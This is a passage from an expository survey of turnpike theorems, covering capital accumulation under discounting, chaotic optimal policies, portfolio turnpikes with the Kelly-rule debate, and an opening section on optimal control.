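A simple alternative plan is to move to the turnpike, stay there, and leave in time to meet the target. Joining and leaving take a fixed number of periods, so this plan's total is T·u* minus a fixed amount. The best plan's total must be at least as high. When the two totals are compared, T·u* cancels, as the growth factor did in Radner's proof, so τ is at most C/δ, where C combines the losses from joining and leaving with the difference in value between the first and last stocks. If C is 1 and δ is 0.04, the best plan spends at most 25 periods outside the tolerance, however long it lasts.

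The proof requires that the rival plan be possible. Gale proved that an economy can get from one collection of stocks to another if both are *expansible*, meaning that the economy could turn each into a collection with more of every good in one period. The proof also requires that any departure from the turnpike lose value. If several ways of running the economy tie at the turnpike's prices, the proof establishes convergence only to the von Neumann facet, as in McKenzie's earlier theorems.

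Forestry illustrates both parts of the theory, since trees of different ages are different goods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hectare of trees holds 10 tonnes of timber after one decade, 30 after two and 40 after three. Trees felled after two decades give the most timber per decade of growth, 15 tonnes. In the golden rule forest, half the land has trees in their first decade and half has trees in their second, and the forester fells the older half every decade. Khan and Piazza prove turnpike theorems for a forester who inherits one mix of ages and must hand over a given mix at the end. Over a long enough plan, this forester should keep the forest near the golden rule most of the time, even if the two mixes are the same.

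But this forester must prefer a steady supply of timber. A forester who cares only about the total could replant the whole forest at once and fell it all every second decade. This still yields an average of 15 tonnes a decade, so they would have no reason to move towards an even mix of ages. Khan and Piazza therefore assume a condition on the benefits of timber that rules out such endless cycles.

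Plans can also converge when there is no steady state. The proofs in *Turnpike Theory* (McKenzie, 1976) allow utility and technology to change over time and don't require a balanced path. Two agents with the same changing utility and technology but different starting stocks can still end up on nearly the same path.

### Why discounting makes the proof harder

When the discount factor β is below 1, a loss of δ that occurs t periods from now counts as β<sup>t</sup>·δ today. Losing δ in every period forever therefore adds up to a discounted loss of δ/(1 − β), which may be smaller than the loss from joining the turnpike.

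Suppose again that joining the turnpike means a one-time loss of 1 and that staying away means a loss of 0.04 per period. Without discounting, the losses from staying away reach 1 after 25 periods. At β = 0.95, they add up to only 0.8 even if the agent stays away forever, so the comparison with the simple rival plan no longer rules out staying away. At β = 0.99, they add up to 4 and the argument works again. The agent with β = 0.95 may well join the turnpike too, but proving this requires a different argument.

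José Scheinkman's 1976 theorem applies to patient agents, those with discount factors close enough to 1. He first showed that the best path must come near the steady state at least once, because a path that never did would lose too much value. He then proved that once the path comes near enough, it stays near and converges to the steady state. David Cass and Karl Shell published another theorem for patient agents in the same year. Both results require smooth functions.

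McKenzie's theorem of 1983 replaces the total loss with a measure that discounting doesn't shrink in the same way. Let k<sub>t</sub> be the agent's stocks at date t and q<sub>t</sub> the values that it places on one more unit of each, and let k and q be the same quantities on the turnpike. McKenzie followed the product

$$L_t = (q_t - q)\cdot(k_t - k) .$$

With one good it is easy to see that L is never positive. An agent with more corn than the turnpike stock values another grain less than it would on the turnpike, so one bracket is positive and the other negative. The same holds overall with many goods. As long as the path stays outside the tolerance,

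$$L_{t+1} \ge \frac{L_t}{\beta} + \delta .$$

Dividing a negative L by β lowers it, while adding the value loss δ raises it. If L starts at −1 and δ is 0.1, the increase is larger than the decrease at β = 0.95. Staying outside the tolerance would then make L positive by the fifteenth period, which is impossible, so the path must have entered the tolerance before then. At β = 0.9 the decrease is larger at the start, and the inequality does not show that the path ever enters the tolerance.

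Under the resulting *neighbourhood turnpike theorem*, the best path for a patient enough agent eventually enters a neighbourhood of the turnpike, or of its facet if there are ties, and stays there. Within that neighbourhood, the path may keep cycling rather than converge. A smaller neighbourhood requires a discount factor closer to 1. With low discount factors, cycles can be large and paths can be chaotic.

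The one-good economy with diminishing returns has none of these problems. Its capital stock moves steadily towards the modified golden rule level from above or below, whether β is 0.95 or 0.5.

Discounting also weakens what we can say about agents that plan slightly less than perfectly. At β = 0.95, all periods after period 200 together count for less than a thousandth as much as the present one, so an agent could do something absurd from then on and still have a nearly optimal plan. In *On the relation between turnpike properties for finite and infinite horizon optimal control problems*, Grüne, Kellett and Weller (2017) therefore define the discounted turnpike property for near-optimal plans only up to a chosen date. The later the date, the closer to optimal the plan may have to be. With that definition and some regularity conditions, they prove that a problem has the property over long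 finite horizons exactly when it has the property over an infinite one.

### How much the agent accumulates, and of what

In Ramsey's problem, an agent that starts with little corn builds up its stock because it wants to eat. This gives some support to the claim that agents would want to accumulate resources, which Radner had to assume in his model. But the agent stops accumulating at a finite stock. At β = 0.95 it holds 0.178, eats 68 percent of every harvest and plants only enough to keep the stock constant. Even an agent that doesn't discount the future stops at 0.192, less than a fifth of the largest stock the land could sustain.

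More stock would still help this agent, but not enough to be worth giving up consumption for. If somebody doubled its stock overnight, the agent would accept the gift, but three periods later its stock would be 0.183.

The finite stopping point depends on diminishing returns. Suppose instead that land were unlimited and each grain planted always yielded 1.1 grains. An agent with logarithmic utility and β = 0.95 would then plant 95 percent of every harvest, and its stock would grow by 4.5 percent a period forever. With β = 0.9, its stock would shrink by 1 percent a period. Whether such an agent accumulates without limit therefore depends on its technology and patience.

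For agents with the same technology, the one-good turnpike depends only on patience. The formula f′(k) = 1/β doesn't contain u, so an agent with logarithmic utility and one with linear utility have the same turnpike, 0.178, although they approach it at different speeds. Two agents with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.5 have different turnpikes, and a longer horizon doesn't change that.

With several consumption goods, the turnpike also depends on which goods the agent prefers. Suppose one field can grow wheat and rice, each from its own seed, and a crop's harvest is (share of the field)<sup>2/3</sup> × (seed)<sup>1/3</sup>. A field with only one crop gives the same harvest as before. One agent's utility is 0.8 log(wheat) + 0.2 log(rice), and another's is 0.2 log(wheat) + 0.8 log(rice). Both have β = 0.95.

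Each crop must satisfy the modified golden rule, so each agent plants 0.178 units of seed per whole field. Each agent should divide its land between the two crops in proportion to their weights in its utility function. On its turnpike, the first agent therefore plants 0.143 of wheat and 0.036 of rice, and the second plants 0.036 of wheat and 0.143 of rice. They choose different mixes because their tastes differ, but they plant the same total because it depends on patience and technology.

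In Radner's economy, two planners who wanted different goods at the end could share one mix of stocks until shortly before then, because their preferences mattered only at the end. The wheat eater and the rice eater want different goods in every period, so they divide the field differently from the first planting onward.

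## Agents that discount the future heavily

The turnpike theorems for economies with many goods apply to agents that are patient enough. *On the indeterminacy of capital accumulation paths* (Boldrin and Montrucchio, 1986) showed that no such theorem holds in general for very impatient agents. If the discount factor β is small enough, the stocks of a perfectly rational agent can follow almost any path, including one that looks random.

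Their theorem is about *policies*. A policy is a rule θ that gives next period's stock for each possible current stock. If θ(x) = 1 − x, for example, an agent with a stock of 0.2 holds 0.8 next period and 0.2 the period after that.

Let x be the stock at the start of a period, y the stock the agent leaves at the end, and u(x,y) the most satisfaction it can get during the period. In the corn economy with logarithmic utility, u(x,y) is log(x<sup>1/3</sup> − y). In a standard growth problem, u is concave, which rules out increasing returns. It rises with x and falls with y, because leaving more stock means consuming less.

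The theorem applies to any closed, bounded and convex set of stocks, and to any policy that keeps the agent within the set and is twice continuously differentiable, meaning that its slope and curvature change without jumps. For every small enough β, some standard growth problem has exactly this policy as its best plan. How small β must be depends on the policy.

### Building the problem backwards

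The proof starts from the policy and works out a utility function that makes it optimal. With one good and stocks between 0 and 1, let

$$W(x,y) = -\tfrac12 y^2 + y\,\theta(x) - \tfrac12 L x^2 + a x ,$$

where L and a are positive numbers to choose later. The slope of W in y is θ(x) − y, so for any x, W is greatest at y = θ(x). Call this greatest value V(x), and define the agent's utility as

$$u(x,y) = W(x,y) - \beta V(y) .$$

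A plan is optimal if it satisfies the Bellman equation, which states that the value of a stock is the best available sum of utility now and discounted value next period:

$$V(x) = \max_y \,[\,u(x,y) + \beta V(y)\,] .$$

The expression in brackets equals W(x,y) by construction. Its maximum over y is V(x), which the agent reaches by choosing y = θ(x). The equation therefore holds, and θ is the optimal policy.

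We still have to check that u is concave, which depends on β. V contains the term −½Lx², so −βV(y) adds +½βLy² to u. This term is convex, but the concave term −½y² outweighs it if βL is small. L must also be large enough for −½Lx² to outweigh the curvature that θ introduces through yθ(x). If β is small enough, βL can be small even when L is large.

The policy θ(x) = 4x(1 − x) is a standard example of chaos. With L = 32 and β = 0.01, the term −½y² contributes −1 to the second derivative of u in y, and −βV(y) adds at most 0.4, so u curves downward in y. Concavity also requires the product of the second derivatives in x and y to be at least the square of the cross derivative. The product is always at least 21 and the square is at most 16, so u is concave. At β = 0.1, −βV(y) would add as much as 4, and u would no longer be concave.

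The linear term ax adds ax − βay to utility in each period, which makes u rise with x and fall with y if a is large enough. In the example, a = 101 is large enough. Over a whole plan, the βay that the agent loses in one period cancels the discounted gain from the same stock in the next, leaving only a times the initial stock, so the term doesn't affect which plan is best. Because the term is linear, it doesn't affect curvature either.

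Kaushik Mitra (1998), in *On capital accumulation paths in a neoclassical stochastic growth model*, follows the same construction for any number of goods and extends it to economies with random shocks. His W has (y − y°)·θ(x) where the version above has yθ(x), with y° a fixed stock. The extra piece doesn't depend on y, so the best choice is still θ(x). He also gives a discount factor below which the construction always works:

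$$\beta^{**} = \max_{0<\alpha<1} \frac{\alpha}{\gamma^2/(1-\alpha) + 2\ell r} .$$

Here γ is the steepest slope of the policy, r is its greatest curvature, and ℓ is the greatest distance between two stocks in the set. For the policy 4x(1 − x), these are 4, 8 and 1, which gives a β of about 0.0107.

### Some problem, not every problem

The three agents in the table have the same technology, β (0.01) and initial stock (0.2). They differ only in their running objectives, each constructed as above.

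| Period | θ(x) = (x + 0.5)/2 | θ(x) = 1 − x | θ(x) = 4x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.800 | 0.640 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 0.200 | 0.922 |
| 3 | 0.463 | 0.800 | 0.289 |
| 4 | 0.481 | 0.200 | 0.822 |
| 5 | 0.491 | 0.800 | 0.585 |

The first agent's stock settles at 0.5, the second's alternates and the third's never settles. A copy of the third agent has the same technology, discount factor and objective, but starts with a stock of 0.201 instead of 0.200. Their plans soon diverge, and after nine periods the original holds 0.96 and the copy 0.45.

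Therefore, if we know only that a rational agent maximises a concave objective and discounts the future heavily, we can't infer that it will build up its stocks or that they will settle at any level.

The theorem is much weaker evidence about how impatient agents usually behave. It shows that for any smooth policy there is *some* growth problem whose solution is that policy, and the proof constructs the utility function to fit the policy. It doesn't show that erratic plans are common in the problems economists write down for other reasons. In the corn economy, an agent with a β of only 1/16 still moves steadily towards a constant stock of about 0.003.

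Erratic plans also occur in models that economists did not build to produce them. *Complicated Dynamics and Parametric Restrictions in the Robinson-Solow-Srinivasan (RSS) Model* (Khan and Mitra, 2020) studies an established two-sector growth model in which chaos can be optimal. Researchers had shown this for one case in 2005. Tapan Mitra, the co-author of the 2020 paper, also worked on the limits discussed below.

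### How impatient the agent must be

Later researchers asked how large β can be before a given kind of path becomes impossible. *Some notes on discount factor restrictions for dynamic optimization problems* (Sorger, 2008) surveys these limits and improves some of them.

One of his conditions gives the limit for 4x(1 − x). Draw the tangent to V at a stock x, and let D(x,y) be the amount by which V lies below this tangent at another stock y. If θ is the best policy and V is smooth, then

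$$D(x,y) \ge \beta\, D(\theta(x),\theta(y)) .$$

Under the policy 4x(1 − x), an agent with no stock stays at zero, while an agent with a tiny stock y has about 4y next period. Near the tangent point, the shortfall D grows with the square of the distance, so quadrupling the distance makes D about sixteen times as large. The inequality then requires 16β ≤ 1, so the policy can be optimal only if the discount factor β is at most 1/16.

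Conversely, if the slope of a policy never exceeds S in absolute value, the policy is optimal in some concave problem for every β up to 1/S². The steepest slope of 4x(1 − x) is 4, so the limit of 1/16 is exact when V is smooth. The lower figure of 0.0107 comes from the construction used in the proof.

The *tent map* is another chaotic policy, with θ(x) = 2x for stocks up to 0.5 and 2 − 2x for larger stocks. Its slope has absolute value 2, so it can be optimal at any β up to 1/4.

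Economists derive an upper limit on β from *topological entropy*, a measure of how complicated a policy's paths are. Suppose an observer measures stocks with limited precision and counts how many paths look different over T periods. If the entropy is κ, this count grows by a factor of about e<sup>κ</sup> with each extra period. Luigi Montrucchio, Gerhard Sorger and Tapan Mitra proved in the 1990s that this factor can't exceed 1/β. Sorger later tightened the limit to 1/√β for problems with smooth V. Under the tent map the count doubles every period, so β can't exceed 1/2 in general, or 1/4 if V is smooth.

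Both limits allow some chaos at any β below 1, but less as β rises. At β = 0.95, the number of distinguishable paths can grow by at most 5.3 percent a period, or 2.6 percent if V is smooth.

In 1994 Sorger showed in *Period Three Implies Heavy Discounting* that a single stock can follow a three-period cycle only if the discount rate exceeds 82 percent per period, which means a β below about 0.55. Two years later Tapan Mitra, and separately Kazuo Nishimura and Makoto Yano, lowered the bound on β to (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382, and showed that this is the lowest bound that holds in every case.

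For cycles of four periods, the upper limit on β depends on the order in which the agent visits its four stocks. If the stock climbs for three steps and then falls back to the bottom, β can be at most about 0.296. For two of the other orders, β can be at most 0.172. If the agent alternates between the two lower stocks and the two higher ones, the only limit is β < 1.

### The length of a period

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how long a period lasts. A discount factor of 1/16 over one year is a discount rate of 1,500 percent a year, which few people would consider reasonable. Over twenty years, it is a rate of about 15 percent a year, because 1.15<sup>20</sup> is about 16. The table shows the same conversion for the other limits.

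| Path | β can't exceed | Least yearly rate, one-year periods | Least yearly rate, twenty-year periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x(1 − x), V smooth | 0.063 | 1,500% | 14.9% |
| Four-period cycle, the two stricter orders | 0.172 | 483% | 9.2% |
| Tent map, V smooth | 0.250 | 300% | 7.2% |
| Four-period cycle, three steps up and one down | 0.296 | 238% | 6.3% |
| Three-period cycle | 0.382 | 162% | 4.9% |

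If each period lasts twenty years, an agent with a yearly β of 0.95 has a β of 0.36 per period, which is low enough for a three-period cycle lasting sixty years.

However, we can't choose the length of a period freely. The agent must be unable to revise its stocks within a period, and the technology must allow the whole change in one step. Under 4x(1 − x), for example, a stock of 0.97 falls to 0.12 in the next period. Twenty years might be long enough for such a change in forests or power stations. If an agent can adjust its stocks every month, the relevant β is the monthly one, which is about 0.99 at a yearly discount rate of 15 percent. The limits in the table rule out all five paths at that β.

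### Cycles among patient agents

Cycles of two periods are possible at any β below 1. For example, with θ(x) = 1 − x, β = 0.95, L = 1.02 and a = 2.1, the construction above gives a u that is concave, rises with x and falls with y. An agent that starts with 0.2 then alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. Sorger proves that cycles of 4, 8, 16 and so on are also possible at any β below 1.

This is consistent with Scheinkman's theorem that patient agents converge, because the theorem only guarantees that the best plans for a given utility function converge once β is close enough to 1. How close depends on the utility function, and no single β works for all of them. If we keep the utility function from the example and raise β to 0.97, the swings shrink by about 1 percent a period, so the stock converges, but the swings take about 70 periods to halve.

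Jess Benhabib and Nishimura found in 1985 that two-period cycles can arise in an ordinary economy with two industries, one making consumption goods and the other making capital goods. The cycles require the consumption industry to use more capital per worker than the capital industry. An economy with plenty of capital then does best to make mostly consumption goods, which leaves it with little capital in the next period. It then does best to make capital goods, which brings the stock back up. In the example with θ(x) = 1 − x, the term yθ(x) contains −xy, which has a similar effect because a large stock now makes it less worthwhile to leave a large stock for later.

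### Convergence at any discount factor

Some turnpike theorems do not require patience. They restrict the utility function instead, and the corn economy is the simplest case.

Aloisio Araujo and Scheinkman proved one in 1977 for problems with a *dominant diagonal*. Roughly, a change in the stock at one date must affect the marginal value of that same stock more than equal changes in the stocks just before and after it could. With one good and subscripts for second derivatives, the condition is

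$$|u_{yy} + \beta u_{xx}| > (1+\beta)\,|u_{xy}| .$$

If this condition holds everywhere by some fixed margin, the best paths converge, whatever β is. With several goods, the right side also includes the effects of the other goods. In the alternating example, the left side is 0.981 + 1.02β and the right side is 1 + β. The two are equal at β = 0.95, where the agent alternates forever. At any higher β, the left side is larger and the agent's stock converges. The condition can still hold for an impatient agent if the cross effect u<sub>xy</sub> is small.

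The other restriction is *separable utility*. Suppose a firm with x machines earns R(x) and pays C(y − x) to change their number to y, where R has diminishing returns and each extra change costs more than the last. Alternating between few and many machines would lower the firm's average earnings and add adjustment costs, so it has no reason to do so. In 1978 Scheinkman proved that, in continuous-time problems of this form, the best path converges to a steady state at every discount rate, with any number of capital goods.

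Both theorems show convergence among agents that have the same objective but different starting stocks. Two firms with different earnings functions R can each settle down quickly and still end up with different numbers of machines.

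## Long-horizon investors and the Kelly rule

Unlike the planners in the growth models above, who know exactly what each investment will yield, an investor who buys shares must also decide how much risk to take. *Portfolio turnpike theorems* are about investors who care only about their wealth on some final date but differ in their attitudes to risk. If that date is far enough away, these investors should choose nearly the same portfolio today, even if their attitudes agree only at very high wealth.

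### Three investors

Economists measure attitudes to risk with *relative risk aversion*, written γ. For an investor with γ = 4, a 1 percent rise in wealth makes an extra dollar worth about 4 percent less to them. If the utility of final wealth w is w<sup>1−γ</sup>/(1 − γ), or log w when γ = 1, then γ is the same at every level of wealth.

Suppose that a riskless asset pays 3 percent a year. A risky asset returns 4 percentage points more on average, with a volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly return) of 20 percent. An investor with constant γ should keep the following share of its wealth in the risky asset at all times:

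$$\pi = \frac{\text{excess return}}{\gamma \times \text{volatility}^2} = \frac{0.04}{\gamma \times 0.04} = \frac{1}{\gamma}.$$

With γ = 4 the share is 25 percent, whatever the investor's wealth or horizon.

An investor has wealth W today and will inherit another W on the final date. Its utility is (w + W)<sup>−3</sup>/(−3), where w is its final wealth before the inheritance. Its relative risk aversion is 4w/(w + W), which is 2 when w = W and 3.6 when w = 9W, and approaches 4 as w rises.

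Yamamichi (2025), in *Convergence Rates of Turnpike Theorems for Portfolio Choice in Stochastic Factor Models*, gives a general formula for the best portfolio. When market conditions are constant, the amount to hold in the risky asset is the excess return, divided by the squared volatility, times today's price of the investor's final *risk tolerance*, −U′/U″. For the heir, risk tolerance is (w + W)/4. A claim to its final wealth costs W today, because W is what the heir has to invest, and a certain payment of W in T years costs W·e<sup>−0.03T</sup>. The risky share is therefore

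$$\pi = \tfrac14\left(1 + e^{-0.03T}\right).$$

The table compares the heir with two debtors, who start with W and must pay half of W on the final date. As wealth grows, one debtor's γ approaches 4 and the other's approaches 2.

| Years to the final date | Heir, γ approaches 4 | Debtor, γ approaches 4 | Debtor, γ approaches 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.5% | 15.7% | 31.5% |
| 40 | 32.5% | 21.2% | 42.5% |
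| 100 | 26.2% | 24.4% | 48.8% |
| Limit | 25% | 25% | 50% |

With a ten-year horizon, the heir takes more risk than either debtor. With a hundred-year horizon, the heir holds nearly the same portfolio as the debtor who has the same attitude to risk at high wealth, and the heir's share in risky assets is about half that of the other debtor.

Over a long horizon, the inheritance and the debts become small compared with the wealth that even a cautious investor can be sure of having. This requires a positive riskless rate. If the rate were zero, an inheritance due in a century would be worth as much today as one due tomorrow, and the heir's formula would give 50 percent at every horizon. Greater wealth has the same effect as a longer horizon. With ten times the wealth and the same inheritance, the heir would hold 26.9 percent at ten years.

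The heir's formula allows the heir to finish in debt and repay it from the inheritance, whereas most of the theorems below rule out negative final wealth. At the horizons in the table, the chance of finishing in debt is less than one in a hundred million, so forbidding that would not change the figures.

Unlike the planners in Radner's model, these investors need not leave the turnpike at the end. On a typical path, the heir with a hundred-year horizon finishes with wealth of about fifty times W and a risky share of 25.5 percent on the last day. The inheritance still matters by then only if the heir's investments do badly. If final wealth were W, the risky share would be 50 percent.

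### What the theorems require

Jan Mossin proved the first portfolio turnpike theorem in 1968, for investors whose risk tolerance is a linear function of wealth, as it is for all three investors in the table. *Abstract, Classic, and Explicit Turnpikes* (Guasoni, Kardaras and colleagues, 2011) recounts that Mossin thought his results should hold more widely but would not be easy to generalize. Hayne Leland extended them in 1972 and introduced the term "portfolio turnpike". Stephen Ross and Nils Hakansson widened the class of investors further in 1974. Hakansson required the utility function to lie between two copies of the same power function, one shifted a fixed distance to the left and the other to the right.

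Huberman and Ross (1983), in *Portfolio Turnpike Theorems, Risk Aversion, and Regularly Varying Utility Functions*, found that the best portfolio converges as the horizon lengthens only if the investor's relative risk aversion converges as wealth rises. With important qualifications, this condition is also sufficient. An investor whose γ swings between 2 and 4 forever as wealth rises therefore has no turnpike.

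These early results assumed that returns in different periods are independent. *Portfolio turnpikes* (Dybvig, Rogers and Back, 1999) dropped that assumption and required only that the present value of distant payments shrink towards zero. Its theorem applies to complete markets, in which investors can insure against every risk that affects prices. Guasoni and colleagues also allow incomplete markets. Their two main conditions are that the marginal utilities of two investors become nearly equal at high wealth and that the riskless asset grows without limit.

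Future returns and interest rates may also change, which gives a long-term investor reason to hedge. This hedge is hard to calculate for most utility functions and much easier for constant γ. In markets where one variable drives all the changes, Guasoni and colleagues prove that an investor with a long horizon can replace both its utility with the constant-γ one and its horizon with an endless one, and still be nearly right. *Long Term Optimal Investment in Matrix Valued Factor Models* (2014) extends this to markets driven by a matrix of variables. In these theorems, the original investor and the simplified one stay close over any fixed initial period, such as the first ten years, once the horizon is long enough. If the original investor resembles a log investor at high wealth, they stay close over the entire horizon.

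The turnpike result can fail when the investor also consumes before the horizon. If an investor values consumption and final wealth with the same γ, its risky share does not depend on its wealth. *Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment and Consumption Model* (2018) shows that when the two utilities differ, the risky share can still depend on wealth, however long the horizon.

The convergence is also slow. In the example, the heir's distance from 25 percent is e<sup>−0.03T</sup>/4, which halves every 23 years. Yamamichi proves that, in general, the speed depends only on how fast the price of a distant riskless payment falls and how quickly the investor's utility comes to resemble the constant-γ one as wealth rises. In a class of models with changing interest rates, the hedge converges at the same rate as the rest of the portfolio. Dybvig and colleagues had already objected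 that convergence often takes too long to matter. The objection is strong for someone saving for retirement in forty years, because at that horizon the heir would still hold almost a third more of the risky asset than the turnpike share.

### Maximizing growth

The turnpike share in this market is 1/γ, so a sufficiently patient investor may hold 25 percent, 50 percent or some other share, depending on γ. Many gamblers and some professional investors believe that one of these shares is right for anybody who invests for long enough. That share comes from the *Kelly rule*, which the physicist John Kelly proposed in 1956. The rule is to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth. Thorp (1975), in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*, traces logarithmic utility back to Daniel Bernoulli, around 1730.

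Logarithms come in because returns multiply. A gain of 20 percent followed by a loss of 20 percent leaves 96 percent of the original sum, although the average return is zero. The loss is about 2 percent a period, or half the square of 20 percent. If an investor keeps a share π in the risky asset, its volatility is 0.2π, and its wealth grows faster than the riskless rate by an average of

$$0.04\pi - \tfrac12 (0.2\pi)^2 = 0.04\pi - 0.02\pi^2$$

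a year, measured in logarithms. The first term is the reward for holding the risky asset, and the second is the drag from volatility. The slope, 0.04 − 0.04π, is zero at π = 1, so the Kelly investor puts all its wealth in the risky asset and gains 2.0 percent a year above the riskless rate. At a share of 25 percent the gain is 0.9 percent. At 50 percent, or "half Kelly", it is 1.5 percent, three-quarters of the maximum for half the volatility. An investor that borrows to hold 200 percent has no extra growth at all.

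The same reasoning applies to a biased coin that pays even money. If heads has probability p, tails has probability q, and the gambler bets a fraction f of its money on heads, expected log growth is

$$p\log(1+f) + q\log(1-f).$$

The long-run growth rate is greatest at f = p − q. With p = 0.6, the gambler should bet 20 percent of its fortune on every toss, and the fortune then grows by about 2 percent a toss. Betting more than about 39 percent leads to ruinous losses in the long run, even though every bet is favourable.

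### Breiman's theorems

Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961) proved that the Kelly rule is best in two senses over a long series of independent bets. One is that, as a goal becomes more distant, the expected time to reach it is at least as short under the Kelly rule as under any other strategy, and usually shorter. With the 60:40 coin, a Kelly gambler, who bets 20 percent of their fortune on each toss, takes about 340 tosses to multiply it by a thousand, while a gambler who bets 10 percent takes about 460.

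The other sense concerns the size of the two fortunes. Suppose a rival uses any strategy, and add up the amounts by which its expected log growth falls short of the maximum over an endless series of bets. If this sum is infinite, then with probability 1 the ratio of the Kelly gambler's fortune to the rival's grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the ratio converges, so the rival must have been betting nearly as the Kelly gambler does. *Optimal strategies for repeated games* extends the theory to a much wider range of bets. It also shows that the expected ratio of the rival's fortune to the Kelly gambler's is at most 1 at any date.

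In the market with the 3 percent riskless rate, the Kelly investor therefore overtakes an investor who always holds 25 percent in the risky asset. The chance that the Kelly investor is ahead is 59 percent after 10 years, 68 percent after 40, 77 percent after 100 and 95 percent after about 480. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* likewise finds that superior performance can take a very long time when investments are risky, although a moderate number of bets may be enough when risk is low.

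### Samuelson's objection

Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, criticized using these theorems to advise investors. However long the series of investments, the Kelly rule does not nearly maximize expected utility for utility functions other than the logarithm, though he wrote that authorities had been tempted to believe it would.

An investor can be very likely to end up ahead of another and still have lower expected utility, because the size of its rare losses also matters. After 40 years, the Kelly investor's median wealth is 7.4 times its starting wealth, compared with 4.7 times for the investor that holds 25 percent. But in the worst 1 percent of cases, the Kelly investor has lost at least 61 percent of its money, while the other may still have more than doubled its money.

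For an investor with constant γ, a risky share π is worth as much as a certain growth rate of

$$0.03 + 0.04\pi - \tfrac12\gamma\,(0.2\pi)^2$$

a year. With γ = 4, this is 3.5 percent at a share of 25 percent and *minus* 1 percent at the Kelly share. Over 40 years, the investor values its own best plan as highly as a certain 4.1 times its starting wealth, and the Kelly plan as highly as a certain 0.67 times. Over 100 years the figures are 33 and 0.37. A longer horizon makes the Kelly rule worse for this investor, even as it makes the Kelly rule more likely to win.

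Samuelson accepted Breiman's mathematics. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (Samuelson, 2011), a reprint of a 1979 article, he concedes that the Kelly investor will beat him "with odds that go to one". He had already warned in the 1960s, in *Risk and Uncertainty*, that a virtually certain gain is not completely certain and that the improbable loss would be very large.

### The replies

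Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends the rule as a practitioner but agrees that it maximizes expected utility only for log investors and that it can lose a great deal over any horizon. In one of his simulations, a gambler starts with 1,000 dollars and makes 700 bets with an average profit of 14 percent on the money staked. Over 1,000 runs, the median Kelly gambler finished with 17,269 dollars, 166 finished with more than 100,000, and the unluckiest finished with 18. With half Kelly, the median was only 8,043 dollars, but 954 gamblers came out ahead, compared with 870 with full Kelly.

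A more ambitious reply changes what the investor wants. Harry Markowitz, whose argument Ziemba quotes, pointed out that the Kelly rule becomes the best one if utility depends on the *rate of growth* and not on final wealth, because average growth becomes more predictable over time. Over a century, the Kelly investor's average yearly growth rate has a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points, which an investor with almost any attitude to risk would accept for a higher average. But a difference of 2 points a year for a century multiplies or divides final wealth by about 7. A longer horizon therefore narrows the range of growth rates but widens the range of final wealth. Markowitz's reply is correct for an investor who cares about growth rates, but it doesn't help one who has to live on the money. He also accepted that his result does not oblige an investor with a finite life to follow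 the rule.

David Luenberger instead considered investors with preferences over infinite sequences of wealth, who disregard anything that happens in a finite number of periods. In the simplest case, such an investor should follow the Kelly rule. In other cases, the investor should trade off average log growth against the variance of log wealth. This argument supports the rule only for investors with no final date, so it doesn't address Samuelson's point about those who have one.

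*The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* rejects the appeal to utility altogether. On this view, the logarithm reflects the growth that one investor would experience over a very long time, not the investor's taste. An ordinary expected value instead averages over many imaginary investors, most of whose outcomes the real one will never experience. Its other objection to utility is that people can choose a utility function to justify reckless behaviour. In the example, however, the Kelly rule takes four times the risk that the investor with γ = 4 would choose. The Kelly plan's average growth over endless time is a fact, but an investor needs a further reason to care about it more than about being poor in forty years. Ross (1999) observes that defenders of the rule are in effect calling every other utility function irrational.

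### One turnpike for each class

Samuelson illustrated his objection in letters to Ziemba with three investors who can divide their wealth between cash and a stock that is equally likely to quadruple or to fall to a quarter of its price. Tom, with γ = ½, should hold only the stock; Dick, a log investor, should put half his wealth in it; and Harriet, with γ = 2, should put in two-ninths. These shares are the same whether they invest for one period or a thousand. If Harriet copies Dick, she is no better off by her own standards than if she held only cash. She values her own plan as much as a guaranteed return of 11 percent a period, so copying Dick for ten periods means giving up the equivalent of a guaranteed near-tripling of her money.

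The portfolio theorems therefore give a separate turnpike for each degree of relative risk aversion at high wealth. Ross calls the constant-γ policies the natural "attractors" for investors with distant horizons, "of which the log is just one example". Investors who share a turnpike may still differ in their attitudes to small and moderate wealth, their debts and their expected inheritances. All investors face the same market and want money, whatever they plan to buy with it. A debtor with utility log(w − W/2) converges on the Kelly rule as the horizon lengthens, holding 63 percent in the risky asset with a ten-year horizon, 85 percent with forty years and 98 percent with a hundred.

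Guasoni and colleagues consider a retirement fund whose manager maximizes a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, with each member receiving a fixed proportion of the proceeds. If the final date is distant, the manager should invest as the least risk-averse member would, whatever positive weights the members have. Pooling money therefore doesn't produce a compromise between the classes, and most members will find the fund too risky.

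How soon this happens depends on how the members divide the proceeds. Suppose two members have γ = 4 and γ = 5 and the riskless rate is 3 percent. At the rates Yamamichi derives, the distance between the fund's portfolio and the first member's halves about every 23 years if each member receives a fixed proportion. If the manager instead divides the final sum to maximize the weighted total of their utilities, the distance halves about every 116 years. Under either rule, this fund approaches a risky share of 25 percent. It would approach the Kelly share only if its least risk-averse member were a log investor.

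## The turnpike property in optimal control and repeated replanning

Growth plans and portfolio choices are both cases of *optimal control*, the mathematics of steering a system over time at the lowest total cost. The system can also be an aircraft, a chemical reactor or a stock of fish. Its *state* x describes its condition at a given moment, such as an aircraft's height and speed, and the agent directly sets the *control* u, such as the thrust. The state changes at the rate ẋ = f(x,u), and a *running cost* ℓ(x,u), which is a running objective with the sign reversed, accumulates until a final date T. The agent may also have a terminal target, such as a state the system must reach by T.

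Control engineers came across turnpikes separately from economists. As Faulwasser and Grüne recount in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (2020), Wilde and Kokotovic described the phenomenon in 1972 but called it a dichotomy. The turnpike in these problems is usually the steady state with the lowest running cost, which solves

$$\min_{x,u}\ \ell(x,u) \qquad \text{with } f(x,u) = 0 .$$

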